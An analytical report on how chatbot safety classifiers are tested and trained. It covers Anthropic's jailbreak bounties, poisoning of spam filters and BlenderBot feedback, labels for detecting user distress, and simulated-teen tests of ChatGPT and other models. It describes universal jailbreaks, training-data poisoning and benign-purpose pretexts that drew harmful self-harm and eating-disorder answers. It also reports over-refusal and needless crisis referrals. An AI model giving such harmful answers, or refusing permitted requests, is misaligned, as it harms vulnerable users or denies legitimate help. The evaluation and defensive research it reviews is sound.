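| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

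Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. Exploiting it must have gotten answers to six or seven of the eight questions, since no attack got answers to all eight.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would still be a more than 10% chance of finding one or none. The table may also understate the improvement, because Anthropic raised the top reward for the later tests and gave participants sample questions with their scoring checklists, so the last two systems may have faced better-prepared attackers. The fall in computation required is much larger and doesn't depend on a handful of events.

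A footnote at least as important as the paper's table covers the cascade without the probe. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of this system that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers report no such result for the final version, but that doesn't show it would withstand experts with the same tools.

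### What the 0.05% refusal rate counts

In a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, a system scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results. It would have refused one request in 2,000.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which presumably includes some correct refusals. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is very low. The classifier's precision could still be anywhere from poor to excellent, because nobody has reported how many of the flagged requests were dangerous.

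Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. That figure compares the rate with the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals from 2025, which was based on about 19 conversations. In the 2026 comparison, Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

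An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemist may meet refusals far more often than one request in 2,000. The figure covers only one group of weapons risks, so it can't be applied to the newer cyber classifiers on Claude Opus 5.

### Bounties as evidence

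Like other adaptive tests, a bounty covers only the attacks that people tried, and the experts who broke the cascade show what it can miss. More hours of testing help, but the testers' skill and methods also matter. A thousand hours of people repeating known tricks would reveal less than a few weeks of work by one specialist with a good automated search.

Participants in the 2025 bounty earned the payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. A state or a well-funded criminal group could value a working jailbreak at far more than $15,000 and would have no reason to report it.

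The choice of questions also affects the result. In the 2025 bounty, only four reports answered the hardest question with half the required detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. With ten questions like the easiest one, the same participants might well have found a universal jailbreak against the same classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect the bounty to real harm, which they present as an illustration and not an estimate. For example, if a dangerous project has ten independent steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent, since a method that works on one question makes success on the next more likely, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail.

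The bounties did not test harms outside the target questions. They offered no reward for getting the chatbot to help with fraud or harm a user in distress, or for making the classifier block someone else's harmless request. They also tested a chatbot that answered set questions, so they did not measure how the classifiers perform when Claude works as an agent with files and tools.

The bounties did not cover poisoning either, although participants may have had a way to attempt it. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training, which implies that Anthropic had trained on exchanges from others. A participant could in principle submit material designed to corrupt the next classifier, much as Huang and colleagues did with their laboratory copy of Rapid Response. This route would be harder to exploit than a public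 feedback button, because Anthropic knows who its participants are and can check a few hundred reports by hand.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

*The War Against Spam*, by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons helped determine each sender's reputation and supplied training examples for the filter. A spammer with enough accounts could therefore influence both by sending mail to those accounts and marking it "Not Spam".

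Spammers have tried to poison spam filters by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced groups did this regularly. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figures for how many false reports entered the training data or how much spam got through as a result. The attempts are good evidence that real attackers use this method, but not that it works.

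The Gmail groups wanted the filter to miss spam, whereas the laboratory attack on SpamBayes made the filter flag legitimate mail as spam. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) told the SpamBayes mailing list that the laboratory attack closely resembled one described in 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers use attacks of that kind. This may be because spammers earn money when spam arrives and usually gain nothing when a stranger's legitimate mail is filtered out.

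Evasion without poisoning was also common. Bursztein describes a spammer who hid the names of reputable websites in a part of the email that Gmail didn't display. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled the same tactic, which affects the training data only if the filter later learns from the message.

Gmail's training data could also be mislabeled without any attacker. Users label only the filter's mistakes, so the engineers had to choose which of the unreported messages to treat as correctly classified. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. False alarms are even harder to learn from, because many users rarely open their spam folder.

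To resist false reports, Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, though he describes an active black market in accounts that would help attackers get around this limit. He also suggests running each new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and not launching the new one if it fails on a curated set of known attacks and normal messages.

### Hostile and mistaken feedback at Meta

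In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, having planned from the start to train the chatbot on its conversations with the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the live model did not update itself and that training took place in large batches, so the researchers could examine the data first.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rough rule, about 26% were adversarial.

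Users marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate. Three crowdworkers then judged each of these replies, and by majority vote they rated 45.8% of them good. The marks still carried some information, since crowdworkers approved of 82.5% of the replies that had no feedback. But a developer who trained on the marks alone would have taught the model that many acceptable replies were bad.

Crowdworkers approved of 50% of the replies that users marked in adversarial conversations and 44% of those marked in ordinary ones, so trolls can't explain most of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Some honest users may have had a stricter idea of what is inappropriate, or known something about the conversation that a crowdworker would miss. A filter that removes only hostile users would leave this disagreement in the data.

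Xu and colleagues combined the crowdworkers' judgements with users' feedback to train a model that rates messages, then used its ratings to retrain the chatbot. The public's feedback therefore influenced the training of both models, but neither was a deployed safety classifier. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, so noisy feedback can be useful if someone checks it.

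In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how hostile feedback affects a safety classifier. They simulated users who contributed messages labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Half of the users in each hostile test were trolls. The researchers compared ordinary training with a filter that trains models on part of the data and uses them to predict the labels in the rest. The filter then removes every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, along with any remaining message whose label disagrees.

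| Behaviour of the simulated trolls | Classifier error, ordinary training | Classifier error, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 12% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 28% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to misbehave more than once. In the test with reversed labels, the error rate rose from 12% to 19% when the filter removed only individual messages.

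The last row is the most worrying because the filter made the classifier worse. The trolls in that test sent messages that are hard to classify, so the model's predictions were a poor basis for deciding which users to trust. About a third of the data the filter removed was good, which may explain part of the decline.

These effect sizes don't transfer directly to a chatbot company. The training sets had only about 200 messages, and few services would expect half of their contributors to be hostile. The simulation also didn't test attackers who spread bad labels across many accounts. Ju and colleagues tested their methods on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and considering each user's messages together again improved troll detection. But those users hadn't supplied any labels, so this didn't test real poisoning.

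### Attacks that did not reach a classifier's training data

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a doubtful example of poisoning. Microsoft launched it in March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, and within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages. CNN (2016) reports that users found they could make Tay repeat whatever they typed, and tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack.

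It is unclear whether Tay learned anything from these users. Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld, but many people believed that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary. The users poisoned the chatbot only if it learned from those phrases. If it just echoed them, the users exploited a badly designed feature. They changed what Tay wrote in either case, but neither explanation requires a safety classifier to have learned from them.

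Coordinated false reporting can also do harm when no classifier is trained on the reports. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein describes this episode and mentions a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Such attacks target the system that turns reports into penalties. He advises companies never to let reports trigger a penalty directly, and to check first whether the reports are authentic and what other evidence supports them.

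Some attackers made innocent people look guilty instead of reporting them. Bursztein writes that Google had seen countless cases in which someone artificially boosted legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get its owner penalised. This is false-triggering against a third party in a production system, and as in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory attack with planted text, the victim did nothing to cause it.

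## Where the labels for distress come from

Anthropic got labelled weapons examples by having a model write them to order, and Gmail got spam labels from its users' reports. Distress has no equally convenient source of labels, so researchers have tried several substitutes, mostly on social media posts, each of which introduces its own kind of error.

### People who read the text

A clinician who reads what someone wrote is the most natural judge of that person's distress. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, started with 635 Twitter users who said they had schizophrenia. Two clinicians read each user's disclosure with the ten posts before it and the ten after, and judged 153 of the disclosures genuine.

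The clinicians' kappa was 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). It was calculated only on the "genuine" and "noisy" verdicts, so it seems to leave out the "maybe" cases, which were presumably the hardest. The usual weakness of this method is missing context, because a psychiatrist reading 21 posts can't ask a follow-up question.

Clinicians' time is expensive, so larger collections rely on paid raters. *Detecting and Explaining Crisis* (Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman, 2017) used about 106,000 short posts from Koko, an anonymous peer-support service accessed through messaging apps. At least three crowdworkers judged whether each post showed a crisis, which included suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and abuse. They labelled about 20% of posts as showing a crisis and agreed more than 95% of the time.

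Raters can agree often by chance when most answers are the same. Two people who each picked 20% of posts at random would agree 68% of the time. If the 95% refers to pairs of raters, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about (0.95 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.84, which is still high. The best classifier found 77% of the crisis posts in a test set. But raters can only judge what a post reveals, and if they all misread a post, a classifier that misreads it the same way is scored as correct.

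Agreement also depends on the instructions. For *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) had three psychology students sort 14,800 Chinese texts into 11 categories, such as active suicidal thoughts, passive suicidal thoughts and questions about someone else's risk. Most of the texts came from mental health dialogues, including 4,000 from real conversations between people and machines, so they resemble chatbot messages more than tweets do.

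The students' kappa was only 0.51 to 0.57 in the first three rounds. It rose to between 0.74 and 0.82 after they discussed their disagreements with experts and revised the categories, and it stayed above 0.7 in the 27 large batches that followed. Qiu and colleagues sent any batch with a kappa below 0.6 back for revision.

Consistent labels make a classifier easier to train, but three students who follow the same labeling rule can all misjudge the person who wrote the message. The dataset also has very few of the most urgent cases, with only 22 of its 15,010 labels marking preparation for a suicide attempt.

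### Disclosures, forums and keywords

Researchers can label distress without hiring readers by using something the user has already done. One common method is to search for people who have publicly stated a diagnosis. *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) examined a widely used Twitter collection of this kind, with 477 people who had disclosed depression and 872 controls. A pattern search found the disclosures, and experts checked that they were authentic.

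People who announce a diagnosis may differ from those who don't, and some of the controls may be depressed too. Harrigian and Dredze also noticed an unexpected number of Harry Styles and Demi Lovato fan accounts in the depression group, and daily horoscopes were unusually common among the controls. A classifier trained on this data could therefore improve its score by recognising pop fans instead of signs of depression.

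A disclosed diagnosis may also be out of date, because the person may have received it years earlier or have since recovered. In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) annotated 598 Reddit posts about depression diagnoses with timing information, which most earlier research had ignored.

Labelling posts by forum provides far more data. In *Robin*, DiPietro, Hazari and Vosoughi (2022) collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts. They gave the label "suicidal" to all 220,941 posts from SuicideWatch, a forum where people ask for help with suicidal thoughts, and "not suicidal" to all the posts from 13 other forums.

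Five paid raters then read each of 1,000 posts, half from each group. The majority judged that 102 of the 500 posts labeled suicidal were not suicidal, and that 13 of the other 500 were. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78. If the sample is representative, raters would reject about 45,000 of the suicidal labels in the full collection and find about 23,000 suicidal posts among the rest.

The raters weren't experts, and DiPietro and colleagues think some of the disputed posts could well be suicidal in context, so the check doesn't establish who was right. It still shows how much the choice of label matters, because a classifier that agreed with the raters about every post would appear to miss 20% of the suicidal ones.

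A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, matched Robin's forum labels with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the raters' majority verdicts. The classifier may have detected signs of distress that the raters missed, but it may also have learned what SuicideWatch posts look like, much as Fomin's classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from.

Keyword searches limit the material before anyone labels it. DiPietro and colleagues criticise several Twitter collections made this way. One of them has 34,306 posts, of which experts labelled 3,984 as suicidal, according to Qiu and colleagues' list of datasets. The experts saw only posts that the search had found, so the collection omits people who never used the chosen words. A classifier can then do well on such a collection by relearning the keywords.

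### Language models as judges

Language models can label text much faster than people, but their labels depend heavily on the instructions they are given. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,605 posts that a language model had written to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 three sets of instructions.

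| Instructions to GPT-5 | Indirect posts caught | SuicideWatch posts caught | F1 on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as a balanced expert | 52% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Be sceptical and require strong evidence | 56% | 90% | 0.88 |
| Treat even subtle signs as risk | 99% | 99.98% | 0.71 |

The third set of instructions looks best only if one ignores false alarms. The Reddit test used almost equal numbers of posts from SuicideWatch and a general forum for teenagers. GPT-5's recall was nearly perfect, so its F1 score of 0.71 implies that it also flagged about four in five posts from the teenagers' forum. A stronger model doesn't guarantee better labels either, since the less capable GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the indirect posts with the expert instructions.

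Song and colleagues used these models as classifiers, but a company that used the models' outputs as training labels would pass the same differences on to its own classifier. The set of indirect posts also contains no harmless posts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. The posts are labeled suicidal only because a model was asked to write suicidal posts, and no person in distress wrote any of them.

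### A test on diagnosed patients

A medical diagnosis usually rests on an interview with the person, so researchers can use it to check labels that are easier to collect. Ernala and colleagues recruited 88 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 55 healthy controls, all clinically screened, who shared their Facebook or Twitter archives.

The researchers trained three classifiers on Twitter users with substitute labels and a fourth on most of the clinical participants. They then tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and nine controls. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

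| Training label for schizophrenia | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on clinical participants | Patients caught, of 20 | Controls flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a support organisation's account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Disclosed a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Disclosed a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

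The classifier trained on the label that scored best in ordinary testing did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means that it usually ranked healthy people above patients. Followers of a schizophrenia charity include carers, professionals and campaigners, who write a lot about mental health. The classifier learned to treat that vocabulary as a sign of illness and swearing as a sign of health, so it flagged a healthy person who had mentioned mental health in passing and missed a patient who swore a lot.

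Having clinicians check the disclosures helped, but the classifier trained on them still did no better than chance. It missed one patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies. That patient's diagnosis was correct, but the posts gave little sign of it.

The size of these drops is uncertain. With only nine controls, one person changes the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. The substitute labels also came entirely from Twitter, while 99% of the clinical participants' posts came from Facebook, so the first three classifiers, unlike the fourth, were tested on a new platform as well as a new population.

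Ernala and colleagues tried to rule out a platform effect by measuring how similar the language on the two sites was, on a scale where 1 is identical. The scores were 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls, which they considered close enough to combine the data. Yet the charity followers' language scored 0.91 against the patients' language, and the classifier trained on the followers failed badly. The two comparisons used somewhat different methods, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer. The study is good evidence that success on substitute labels can be misleading, but weaker evidence about how much of the failure the labels caused.

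Diagnoses can also be wrong or missing. People who never seek care have no record, and DiPietro and colleagues cite research in which 75% of people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition in the previous four weeks. A diagnosis also describes a condition that may last for years, while a chatbot has to determine whether someone is at risk now. Asking people directly can also miss those at risk. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study of patients who died by suicide, in which 78% had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations.

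### Other platforms and later years

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across several social media platforms. They found that classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another, and that confounding factors can make results on a single dataset look too good. This supports the worry about Ernala and colleagues' mixture of Twitter and Facebook, and also matters for anyone training a chatbot's distress classifier on Reddit.

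The passage of time did less damage. Harrigian and Dredze collected newer tweets from people in the 2015 depression dataset and trained a separate classifier for each three-year period. The AUC was 0.71 for 2012–2015, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021. If most of the depression labels no longer applied, the AUC would probably have fallen further. But the classifiers may have relied on stable traits that have little to do with depression, such as being a pop fan, and the researchers couldn't determine which explanation was right.

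Some researchers have tried to tie the labels more closely to symptoms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) reports that models transfer better between datasets when they have to base their decisions on the symptoms in PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. *MentalBench* (2026) tests language models against the criteria in the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Written criteria make the expected answer clearer, but a model that applies them well to a description of symptoms may still do poorly with a user who doesn't describe any.

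Nobody seems to have directly replicated Ernala and colleagues' test with a larger group of patients. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) still treats the clinical and real-world validity of these models as an open question. Newer models score higher. In *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, a classifier called MentalBERT reached an F1 score of 0.918, but performance again fell consistently when classifiers were moved to another platform.

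### What OpenAI's clinicians agreed on

OpenAI reports that the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's behaviour in 2025 agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were rating whether its responses were desirable, not diagnosing users, so the 23–29% disagreement isn't an error rate for distress labels. Two psychiatrists could agree that a user was in danger but disagree about whether the chatbot had replied well, or both dislike the reply while disagreeing about the danger.

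The figure does show that experts disagree about these conversations. If half the responses were desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and agreement of 71–77% would mean a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. That is close to the psychology students' first attempts. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its expert reviews, so agreement on routine ones may be higher.

OpenAI guides these judgements with taxonomies, its term for written descriptions of sensitive conversations and of good and bad responses to them. It warns that its estimates of how many users show signs of distress may change materially as it refines these documents. A revised definition can change the estimate even if the number of people in distress stays the same.

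### Why a written policy settles more for abuse

If two raters disagree about whether a company's written abuse policy forbids a request, the company can settle the correct label by clarifying the rule. The company may have chosen a bad rule, but it doesn't need to find out anything more about the user.

This works less well for some kinds of abuse. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so Perspective's developers needed panels of ten people. A security researcher may also send the same request as a criminal. The company can still decide to judge only the text and accept the consequences.

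The company could do the same for distress by asking whether a message calls for a crisis response, as Common Sense Media asked its psychiatrists. That label is probably more practical for a chatbot, which has to choose a response and can't make a diagnosis. But a classifier that follows such a rule perfectly can still miss a user in danger whose messages don't meet it. With a weapons request, the text that breaks the rule is itself what the company wants to stop. A distress rule helps only if it picks out people who need help, and the company has to check that against evidence from outside the text.

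### Ordinary errors and attacks

Many errors in detecting distress occur without an attacker. Someone may say that other people would be better off without them and never mention suicide. In Song and colleagues' tests, a BERT classifier caught 97% of SuicideWatch posts but only 88% of the indirect ones, which nobody had altered to fool it. Howard, Maslej and colleagues (2020) found in *Transfer Learning for Risk Classification of Social Media Posts* that their best system for sorting posts on a mental health forum often missed expressions of hopelessness.

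Jokes can be mistaken for distress because people exaggerate about exams and bad days in the same words that others use sincerely. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019) warn in *Suicidal Ideation Detection* that some models learn statistical cues without understanding what the writer means. A joke can also express real distress, so ignoring all jokes would miss some people at risk.

Fiction is hard to classify because the distress in it may be the character's or the user's. A novelist who feels fine may ask a chatbot to improve an alarming scene, while another user may find it easier to describe their own thoughts through a character.

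Grieving people also use many of the same words as people with suicidal thoughts. DiPietro and colleagues included a forum for people bereaved by suicide so that classifiers could learn the difference, but it supplied only 3,305 posts, or 0.3% of the collection. Labeling by forum also marks all of these writers as not suicidal, although bereaved people can be at risk too.

A robustness test that ignores these errors will count them as effects of the attack. Suppose a classifier misses 5 of 100 direct messages and 30 of 100 indirect ones. After a tester edits the indirect messages to evade the classifier, it misses 38, so the edits added eight misses. If the tester compared the edited messages with the direct ones, the attack would seem to have added 33 misses, but 25 of those come from the indirect style. False-triggering tests also need a baseline of unaltered messages, made up of jokes,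 stories and messages about grief.

The tester also has to check that the edited messages still deserve their labels. It's usually clear whether an edited weapons request still asks for the same thing. But an edited message about distress may no longer suggest that the writer is at risk, and then a classifier that doesn't flag it hasn't made an error. It's sensible to have clinicians label both versions without telling them which is the original.

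Evasion is harder to identify in records of real conversations, because a vague message from someone hiding suicidal thoughts can be identical to one from someone who always writes that way. A company that counted every user its classifier missed as an evader would greatly overstate how often people attack the classifier. The records would also overrepresent the cases the classifier flagged, because of the selective labels problem.

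## Tests of distress detection with simulated users

Several research groups have posed as people at risk, usually teenagers, and recorded how a chatbot responded. They wrote the messages themselves so that they would know the intended meaning of each one, which is often impossible to establish for a real conversation. Some groups tested a bare language model and others tested the finished consumer product, so a bad result can have different causes.

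### The first tests, in 2025

In *Jailbreaking LLMs in Suicide and Self-Harm Contexts*, Schoene and Canca (2025) held conversations in which a user asked for information about suicide or self-harm and claimed a harmless purpose. They found that such claims weakened the safeguards. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), who repeated the test in *Beyond Simulations*, note that the original used ChatGPT itself. The original test therefore covered the whole product, but it recorded only the answers, not whether a classifier had flagged the conversation.

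For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds. One asked about suicide and self-harm, one about eating disorders and one about substance abuse, with 20 prepared prompts each, according to Vilcarino (2025). The group also sent its prompts in bulk through OpenAI's API. It judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful, and the rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66%, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. The bulk test did not cover the safeguards in the chatbot app.

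CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* reports that when ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could easily get the information by claiming a harmless purpose. ChatGPT typically warned the user before it gave the harmful material, and it often included a crisis hotline. Better detection alone would not have helped in those cases, because ChatGPT had already responded to the risk.

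In October 2025 the same group published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* describes it as a comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to Patient Safety Learning, researchers sent both models the same 120 prompts and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse.

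### Repeating the tests on newer models

Stamatis and colleagues repeated both tests on six general-purpose models and on Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received funding from the company. The researchers called every model through an API with no system prompt and left out Ash's separate distress classifier and crisis banner. The results therefore describe the chatbots' answers and can't show whether a distress classifier would have flagged the messages.

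The models gave almost no unsafe answers in the repeat of Schoene and Canca's test. The team ran one suicide scenario and one self-harm scenario 100 times on each model, and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained enough information to answer the harmful question. This is good evidence that those two scripts no longer work on these models, but much weaker evidence about other scripts, because these two had been public since 2025 and nobody adapted them to the new models.

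The second test used 30 of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, each sent 100 times. The team then claimed a harmless purpose and recorded the next answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after that claim.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% → 13% | 18% → 34% | 31% → 45% | 20% → 31% |
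| GPT-5.1 | 44% → 54% | 58% → 83% | 54% → 69% | 52% → 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% → 23% | 54% → 52% | 45% → 43% | 43% → 39% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% → 30% | 35% → 80% | 4% → 43% | 17% → 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% → 11% | 40% → 54% | 20% → 36% | 23% → 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% → 58% | 38% → 91% | 25% → 78% | 25% → 76% |
| Ash | 0.4% → 10% | 8% → 18% | 10% → 9% | 6% → 12% |

The overall rate of harmful answers rose with the claimed purpose for every model except GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still gave more harmful answers after the claim than GPT-5 did, because it started from a much higher rate.

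The team didn't test a neutral follow-up message, so some of the increase may also have come from asking twice rather than from the claimed purpose.

A language model judged which answers were harmful, and Song and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 showed how much such verdicts can depend on the judge's instructions. The two tests also set different standards, which may be why GPT-5.1 looked almost perfect on suicide and self-harm in one but gave harmful answers 44% of the time in the other.

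The 3,000 answers per model in each round came from only 30 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Running each prompt a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how a model handles that prompt, but doesn't show how it would respond to other kinds of user. The paper's very small p-values treat the answers as independent, so they overstate the evidence that the differences between models would hold for other prompts.

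Stamatis and colleagues also used 30 suicide-related questions that McBain and colleagues had published in 2025 with clinicians' ratings of risk. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered the highest-risk questions directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, nearly always on the same question. But in the next-highest risk category, GPT-5 answered 34% of questions directly, GPT-5.2 answered 56% and GPT-5.1 answered 79%. This suggests that a small difference in a question can greatly affect whether a model answers it directly.

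Ash answered none of the questions in that second category directly. It gave direct answers only 5% of the time to the lowest-risk questions, such as how many people die by suicide in a year. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this might be indiscriminate avoidance. A student who needs the statistic would see it as over-refusal.

All the models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests. The paper contrasts this with an earlier score of 70% for OpenAI's content moderation service. That service is a classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure how much chatbots have improved.

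### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tests the teen version of ChatGPT as a whole product. That version is a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch on August 18, 2026, and half after.

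To test parental alerts, the evaluators created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters, whose crises involved suicide, self-harm, restricted eating or purging. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

The testers received four alerts in the wider testing, which explains why the Los Angeles Times reported a "handful" and Engadget reported none. Two came before the launch, on an account to which testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The first alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure, and the second arrived three days after it. The other two alerts came after the launch, on an account that received 450 prompts, 251 of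 which warranted a resource. Both arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. None of the later conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on that account produced another alert.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a disclosure is. The evidence is thin. A caption dates the first alert after the launch to August 28, three days after that round of testing began, so the account may not have had weeks of history. Another caption dates the eating-disorder alert to September 11, which may be because OpenAI had launched alerts on that subject the day before.

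The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new ones were free. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and any conversations they held before September 10 could not have triggered the new type of alert. Testing the effect of history would require running the same conversation on old and new accounts that were otherwise identical.

### The dispute over activation

OpenAI objects that the parental controls may not have been fully active, because they take about three hours to take full effect after a parent links an account. The company has since mentioned this delay on a help page. OpenAI also says a technical issue may have held up messages, Engadget reports.

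The testers checked their records and found that they had linked some of the new accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but they stand by their interpretation. They also say that OpenAI confirmed before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. That doesn't establish that the features were active on the test accounts, because a feature can be live across the service and still inactive on an account linked an hour earlier.

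The number of accounts in each group matters, but Common Sense Media doesn't give it. Suppose the testers used 12 accounts and had linked only six of them long enough. If alerts worked 40% of the time and the accounts were independent, the other six would all produce no alerts in about one test out of 20. That result would be hard to reconcile with a reliable system, but it couldn't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

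It also can't show whether the classifier or OpenAI's human reviewers were responsible. A reviewer might have recognised some of the conversations as tests and rightly decided not to alert a parent. In the group's evaluations of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, so a simulated user can trigger an alert, at least in a product with a different design.

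Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. The funding gives the institute a reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, though the institute's verdict was harsh.

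### Missed referrals and unnecessary ones

ChatGPT for Teens also missed more than a quarter of the referrals the psychiatrists considered necessary. It gave a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical resource for 74% of the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, compared with 77% before the launch. The change was much larger for hotlines and varied by subject.

| Subject | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
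|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The chatbot may have detected distress even when it didn't give a hotline. On the same prompts, advice to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, so the chatbot usually responded to the problem. Its answers to the test prompts also became about half as long. A change in how ChatGPT writes its answers seems a more likely explanation than a distress classifier that stopped detecting depression while getting better at detecting substance use, though the latter is possible in principle.

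ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the experts judged that none of the 30 warranted one. If a single threshold controlled these referrals, adjusting it would not solve both problems, because lowering it would add more referrals for ADHD and raising it would remove more for depression.

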